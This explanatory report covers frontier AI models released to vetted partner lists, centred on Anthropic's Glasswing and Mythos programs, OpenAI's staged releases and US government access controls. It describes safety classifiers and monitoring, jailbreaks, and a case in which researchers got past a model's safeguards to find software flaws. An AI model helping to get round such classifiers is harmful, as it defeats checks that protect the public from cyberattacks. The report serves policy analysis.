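# Licensing AI models by distribution list: can access for trusted partners serve as a template for governing frontier AI?

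## What it means to release an AI model to a list

A distribution list is the set of named or vetted organizations allowed to use an AI model that is closed to everyone else. AI companies and the US government call these organizations trusted partners. The practice became important in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, gave about fifty organizations access to a new model instead of putting it on sale. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a trusted-access program, and by June Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading developers as converging on selective access. The US government has since helped decide which organizations get access.

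Some people see these lists as a template for governing frontier models, the general-purpose models about as capable as the best at the time. Others would rather have developers sell such models to everyone with good safeguards, or have a legislature write a licensing system. Much of the disagreement depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model.

### Who holds the model and who can switch it off

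A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Most customers never receive the weights. They use an app or an API, a connection that sends their requests to a model on the provider's servers and returns the answers.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguishes between a model as information, which people can inspect and copy, and as a tool, which they can use remotely without learning enough to rebuild it. Information is hard to control because a developer cannot take it back after sharing it, and the recipient can pass it on to someone less trustworthy. Under the approach Shevlane calls structured access, the developer keeps the model file and lets people use the model only as a tool. This largely avoids both problems, since the developer can monitor requests, limit their number, change the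 rules later and cut off customers who break them.

The most closed option is to keep a model for the developer's own staff. Outsiders may not know it exists, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) also counts as closed some systems that companies announced and then kept to themselves, such as Google's image generator Imagen. Developers can still use closed models heavily in-house. Anthropic's risk report on the model it withheld in April described such use for coding and generating data.

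The most open option is to publish the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes a fully open release, which includes source code and training data, from one where the developer lets the public download some components, usually the weights, and withholds the rest. The difference hardly matters for control. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that once people are free to download a model, nobody can retract it or see clearly who is using it or for what. Solaiman adds that users can more easily disable its safety controls. The only practical limit is hardware, since ordinary computers are unlikely to be able to run the largest models.

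Between these two lie the API open to all, usually called general availability, and the list.

| Way of releasing | Who holds the weights | Who can see the use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Distribution list, with the model on a server | The developer, or a cloud company hosting for it | The developer, so far as it keeps records, and it has vetted each customer | The developer, for one organization or for all |
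| API open to all | The developer, or a cloud company hosting for it | The developer, so far as it keeps records, often knowing little about the customer | The developer, for one account or for all |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who downloads them | Only whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies circulate |

A distribution list determines who can use a model, which is a separate choice from how they use it, such as through an API or by downloading the weights. Kembery and colleagues call these "access groups" and "access styles", and Solaiman treats gating as a choice that a developer makes on top of the choice between hosting and downloads. A developer could in principle send the weights to fifty trusted partners. That would also be a distribution list, though a leaky one, because people share files and passwords with colleagues they trust. The weights of a hosted model can leak too.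 In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

A distribution list looks attractive to a regulator because the developer can see how the model is used and can revoke access. Both abilities come mostly from keeping the model on a server, so an ordinary API has them too. With a list, the developer also knows who its customers are, so it can turn safeguards off for some of them and leave them on for the rest.

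### Staged release and the first APIs

Developers were restricting access years before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because each stage gave users a file they could modify and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses. A better early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered in 2020 through an API to users it had approved. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it would judge case by case (writing social media posts). Shevlane had already suggested the idea behind the 2026 lists, that a developer could serve only customers unlikely to misuse a model, or offer different tiers to different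 kinds of customer.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts Anthropic's decision to withhold its model with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI acted out of general caution, not knowing what cheap machine-written text would do to the world, while Anthropic could point to specific things its model had already done. This contrast holds up better than the post's claim that Anthropic's model was the first since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. That claim is too strong, because Imagen and others like it were also withheld at first.

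### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be unusually secure, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and in many cases it also wrote working code to exploit them.

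The same skill that lets a software company find and patch a security hole lets a criminal find and exploit one. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach the same level before long, some of which might be controlled by careless people, and wanted defenders to have a head start. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but said it aimed to release models of the same class widely once it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In the system card, the safety document published alongside the model, Anthropic attributed its decision not to make the model generally available to its "large increase in capabilities".

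A company has an interest in describing its own product as too powerful to sell, so outside tests matter. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026), an economist's study of the program, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview well ahead of earlier models. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, which real networks often have.

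Eleven outside organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and two sell security software (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were Apple, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 organizations, and Anthropic added about 150 more.

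Partners received a subsidized trial of the model, restricted to finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include scanning code for flaws, testing finished programs without looking at their source code, and penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

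Partners used the model through Anthropic's own API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none needed to receive the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls this arrangement a "gated research preview". The three cloud providers were also launch partners.

### One model in two versions

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. The company attributed the release to changes in its safeguards.

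On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to those on the list. Both are the same underlying model, in what the system card calls "two configurations" (Anthropic, 2026). They differ in their safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and step in when something looks dangerous. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. Anthropic admitted that it had set them to be overcautious, so most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model.

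Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

In April, a company off the list could not use the model at all. From June, anyone could use it for most purposes, but only those on the list could send requests unfiltered. Classifiers now stood between the public and the model's dangerous capability, and people would certainly try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic conceded that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed instead to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help catch them, it began requiring that all data sent to models of this class,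 including data from business customers, be kept for 30 days.

On June 12 a US export-control order interrupted the arrangement, and Anthropic suspended both versions for a time but kept the design. In August the company added an option that fits none of the rows in the table above. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and send back a description of each flaw with a suggested patch, but could not type instructions to the model. Anthropic reasoned that the risk lies mostly in being able to steer the model, and these customers had no way to ask it for an exploit.

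The current version, Mythos 5.2, dates from November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is again the same model as its public twin, at the same price of $8 and $40 per million tokens, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for it. Security teams go through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

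- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorized attacks and exploit development. It is for organizations only, with at most 75 users each.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows at most 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. The original Glasswing members move into this tier.

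Some uses, including extortion and election interference, remain prohibited in every tier. The retention rule has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers can keep existing agreements under which the company stores none of their data. The developer therefore sees less of what its listed customers do than the table suggests.

The word "list" may no longer fit the lowest tier. Applicants are vetted, but a freelance bug hunter with a passport might get access within a week, which is quite different from choosing fifty organizations by invitation.

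### Three things people mean by "licensing"

A license is permission to do something, granted by someone with the power to refuse. People call all of these arrangements licensing, which conflates three questions that have different answers.

One way to release a model to a list is under a company's contract, as in Anthropic's access programs. Anthropic writes the terms and can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and can keep using the public models in the meantime.

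Another question is whether a developer needs a government permit before it releases a model to anybody. To decide, the regulator would examine the model itself. Medicines work this way in most countries. A regulator examines the drug, and once it approves, the manufacturer may sell the drug without asking permission for each pharmacy.

The last question is whether each recipient needs government permission. In this case the government examines the customer, and export control is the familiar example. An export is usually a shipment of goods, software or technology to another country, but US law also counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

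In practice, private restrictions and government controls overlap. Mosk notes that Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China and Russia before Glasswing began, and describes the result as a private restriction that works like an export control, dividing a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. Specialized Access is even harder to classify, because officials help review applicants for a private contract. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations after the June suspension, it did so following the government's approval, which comes close to the government granting permission for each recipient.

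Regulators could also run the tiers instead of developers, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes. Shevlane describes a lighter option and compares it to the rule against selling alcohol to minors, where the state sets the condition, the shop checks the customer, and the buyer needs no permit.

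## How the US government came to help choose who gets access

Anthropic picked its first Glasswing partners itself in April 2026. By late June, it needed the US government's approval to restore any partner's access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI was launching a new model to about 20 companies that officials had approved. In between, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic, and two White House offices privately made a request to OpenAI, but Congress passed no law.

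### The first interventions

Until the spring, the Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone, hoping to beat China. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of new models before they went on sale. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change.

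The White House also took an interest in Anthropic's list, opposing a plan to add 70 organizations to the Mythos Preview program, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The opposition can't have lasted long, because Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June. Still, officials were taking positions on who could join a private company's program before any public document gave them a role in it.

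Trump postponed an order on AI in May and signed a lighter version on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the signed order gave it 30. Politico called the cut a victory for the industry.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending computer systems against hackers, but Section 3 covers access to models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to do two things.

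They had to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could give dangerous information about pathogens but was bad at hacking would fall outside the definition. Developers can't tell from public documents whether a model is covered, though agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate".

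The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality and security. The developer and the government could then choose together which trusted partners would get the model early.

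The 30 days run up to the day the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. Trump's order therefore implies that a powerful model goes to the government first, then to a list, and perhaps later to everybody else. It sets no limit on how long the list stage lasts, and no test for who belongs on the list beyond the broad aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

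Another passage favors wider access. In it, Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, to help critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, possibly including covered frontier models "where appropriate". His examples of operators were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all unlike the technology giants that launched Glasswing.

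Under the disclaimer, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it only stops officials from citing Section 3 as the legal basis for a license. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. It also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. The disclaimer therefore gave developers little protection against an agency that wanted to restrict a model by another route, and ten days later an agency restricted one that way.

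The order also shifted influence among agencies. The departments in charge only had to consult Commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been testing models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. CAISI kept testing models and later examined Anthropic's safeguards and OpenAI's next model.

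### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government sent the company a letter about access to the models. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department imposed the ban using national security export controls, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

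The ban allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running. It described this as recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify some software flaws. The company said weaker public models could do the same. It complied, but called the matter a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear,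 and grounded in technical facts".

In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The model was still shut down three days after release. The agencies were then only ten days into the 60 they had to design a framework, so nobody had yet agreed what passing a government review would mean. On June 16 the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

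Some critics also saw the letter as part of an older dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The two had been in a legal and political fight since February, and the administration had gone to federal court to defend designating the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute grew out of Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which it would provide AI for classified systems. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cites this "bad blood" as a reason not to give officials the benefit of the doubt. The center, a liberal think tank that has steadily opposed Trump, has no direct evidence that the Pentagon dispute led to the export controls. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, or that another administration might have done the same.

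### Approval partner by partner, then withdrawal

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, the government approved a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. The Amazon researchers had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with even fewer safeguards. This suggests that the officials cared mainly about who the users were. A short list of known American organizations is much easier to check than hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

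The government withdrew the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Although the controls were gone, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to expand Mythos 5 access to the rest of the Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The company also made four commitments to the government:

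- It would give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier "in areas relevant to national security", along with their safeguards. Anthropic staff would work alongside the government's testers.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response. It would also let officials see its reports on attackers before publication.
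- It would set up teams to work on security research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It would work with officials and rival companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first commitment goes further than Trump's order, which covers only cyber capabilities and caps the government's early access at 30 days. It covers any area relevant to national security and mentions no cap. None of the four commitments gives officials a say in choosing partners. Anthropic did not describe the commitments as a condition for lifting the controls, and said that they partly reflected work it was already doing. But it announced them in the same post as the end of the shutdown, after more than two weeks in which it couldn't sell its best model, so other developers could infer that such commitments help get controls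 lifted.

### OpenAI's preview and the argument over permission

At the time, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's science policy office and the national cyber director's office had asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

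OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 opened on June 26, the same day the government approved Anthropic's partners. It covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the small, cheap one. About 20 companies took part. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials the model over the previous month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected to need government approval for each customer.

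OpenAI described this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Having officials approve each name is much closer to licensing each recipient than telling the government their names as a courtesy. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI sent the names and then waited to hear that nobody objected, though this would still have given officials a veto.

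The most powerful version, Sol, did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules. In OpenAI's tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. The government had no official threshold to apply, since the agencies had until August to set one.

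OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, began a post about the limited preview with "Bad news". The company said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

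Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which described its limits as voluntary, with Anthropic, which had no choice. The Center for American Progress thinks the contrast is mostly an illusion, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market. That is a fair point about OpenAI's incentives, but it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Axios noted that the government's request to OpenAI also weakened the theory that it had a vendetta against Anthropic, since Anthropic was no longer the only company it was restricting.

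CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the models publicly on Thursday, July 9. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives the same date.

The White House objected to the words "green light". An official said in a statement to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June 2 order and said that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

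This seems right about OpenAI's formal position, since there is no sign that a legal order kept GPT-5.6 off the market. It fits Anthropic's case badly, because the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models outright between June 12 and June 30, and the company brought Mythos 5 back only for organizations that officials had approved. In practice, the two companies ended up with much the same arrangement. Each had a short list, the government had a say in who was on it, and wider release followed once officials were satisfied. Axios described the government and the leading developers as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time".

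### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

Trump's order had also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that groups don't interfere with each other. It also checks that reported flaws are real, decides which ones need fixing first and helps distribute the patches. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the framework's companion.

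A clearinghouse matters to a system of lists because most people who depend on vulnerable software will never be on a list. A rural hospital without access to a model can still install a patch for a flaw that somebody on the list has found. One of Anthropic's June commitments was to take part in the clearinghouse.

A White House official said the framework was ready by the August 1 deadline but would not tell reporters what it contained. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the basic request was for companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public.

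On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios the same day that the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details. That left other developers, researchers and allied governments to guess what it contained, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted.

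Part of the plan still became public a day after the briefing, when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would exempt cheaper open models. By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the plan to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies that had read the rules were the large ones.

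There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A published list of the hacking tasks that make a model "covered" would help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Neither reason explains why the steps for choosing trusted partners, the deadlines and any appeals process are also secret, since publishing them wouldn't help attackers. Trump's order required only the benchmarking process to be classified.

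On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

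### From GPT-6 Astra to December

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent model to go through the finished process. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed it at the Critical level, which GPT-5.6 had not reached. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, and said that the process was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it."

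OpenAI released Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak Access program got it first, and paying customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI planned this quick expansion even though it rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6. One likely reason is that the government had reviewed the model before the launch this time. OpenAI had also slowed the release to do more safety testing.

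However, OpenAI withheld Astra's full cyber capabilities from ordinary customers and gave them only to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government, companies in OpenAI's trusted-access program and others responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the testers, so outsiders can't tell whether officials helped choose them, as the June order envisaged, or OpenAI chose them alone.

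When Anthropic launched version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos in November, it kept its own policy of offering Fable to the public and Mythos only to vetted users. The role officials played before that launch is less clear. If Anthropic kept its June promise, government testers had early access to the models, as long as the models counted as advancing the frontier. Officials still influence who gets Mythos 5.2 by helping to review applicants for its most sensitive cybersecurity tier.

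By then the White House was also collecting voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. On September 29 Trump published a set of them as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published those it had agreed with the six companies.

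By December 31, each company is to have a team monitoring the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the deadlines concerns who may use a model. The government's rules for choosing trusted partners are still in the August framework, which only the participating companies have been able to read.

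## The case for giving vetted organizations access first

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, its maintainers have to write and test a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. Until they do, attackers can exploit the flaw. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and patches often take far longer to reach most users.

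A model that is good at finding flaws does much less to speed up the rest of this process. If a developer sold such a model to everybody at once, with no safeguards, a criminal could find and exploit a flaw on the same day. The maintainer, using the same model, would still need weeks to test a patch and couldn't control when customers installed it. Supporters of distribution lists conclude that equal access favors attackers, at least for a while, so defenders should get the model first.

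In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. On this view, keeping the model from everyone would delay the danger only briefly, and the useful thing to do in the meantime is to patch software.

People outside Anthropic proposed this idea before Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that their May 2025 report proposed small coalitions between AI developers and "keystone defenders". The report named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all became Glasswing launch partners. They compare restricted access to a lockdown early in a pandemic, which gains time without curing anyone. Other researchers call this time an "adaptation buffer", meaning the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, which society can use to prepare.

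A short list can protect many people because patches also reach those who aren't on it. Anthropic chose its June additions partly for this reason, estimating that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Supporters also point out that a list is a cautious way to start, because the developer can monitor a hosted model and cut off a partner. Anthropic's current terms show how much work this takes. By default, a person must be able to review requests that the automated safeguards flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support that, so most Bedrock customers can't join. Members of the lowest tier have until December 15 to stop using API keys, which work for anyone who gets hold of them.

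A developer can then add partners as it learns who uses the model well. Anthropic has said that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will likely need access to the best cyber tools. This concedes a lot to critics of lists, because it means the argument supports a list of fifty or two hundred partners only as an early stage. A developer that stopped there would fail by its own standard.

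US officials make a similar case. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, says the administration's one goal is to deploy the best and safest technology rapidly against any threat. In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the aim was that "defenders have this technology as quickly and at scale as possible", subject to security concerns, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He prefers a flexible arrangement with industry to regulation, which he thinks would be obsolete within 48 hours.

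Others would give the government earlier access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America’s Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* proposes faster access to AI models for vetted teams in places such as the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, and in some cases for private operators of critical infrastructure.

### What the head start produced

Press reports on Glasswing gave a total of 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Those figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, not from the partners' work. They are the model's estimates, made before anyone checked them.

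By May 22, human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and confirmed the model's severity rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for flaws of every severity on that date. The same dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source work, had larger numbers by November:

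| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of reported flaws in May and about 12% in November. The November count includes flaws found by other Claude models and 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review, some of which may be false alarms. A patch only helps people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many do.

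The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), puts the number of fixes at 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure". According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of patching, though it's still small. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

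VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because the issues described were not vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic had already admitted in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

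The partners' results are larger and harder to check. According to Anthropic, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

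The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic raised the partners' total to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The number comes from a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which is a large multiplier to apply to a partial survey. The total also doesn't show how many of the verified flaws were fixed, which is what the head-start argument depends on.

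In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected to being asked to take Anthropic's word for the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, though the Firefox result and the British government's tests suggest otherwise. But his complaint about secrecy has merit. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding a count of how many flaws each partner has fixed.

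Partners probably patch faster than open-source volunteers, because they are fixing their own code with paid staff. The dashboard leaves this work out, but Anthropic's May update offers some indirect evidence. Business customers used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the open-source maintainers had patched. But this also weakens the case for lists, because the product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Anthropic acknowledges in the same update that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

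The open-source scan is the best-documented part of the program, and it shows that early defensive use of a strong model finds real flaws. But it too does little to support a distribution list, because Anthropic could have run it without giving any outside organization access. Evidence for the list has to come from partners searching code that Anthropic can't see, and most of that evidence is self-reported.

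VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low count could equally mean that defenders patched flaws before attackers noticed them, since a flaw patched in time goes unexploited whether or not attackers would have wanted to use it.

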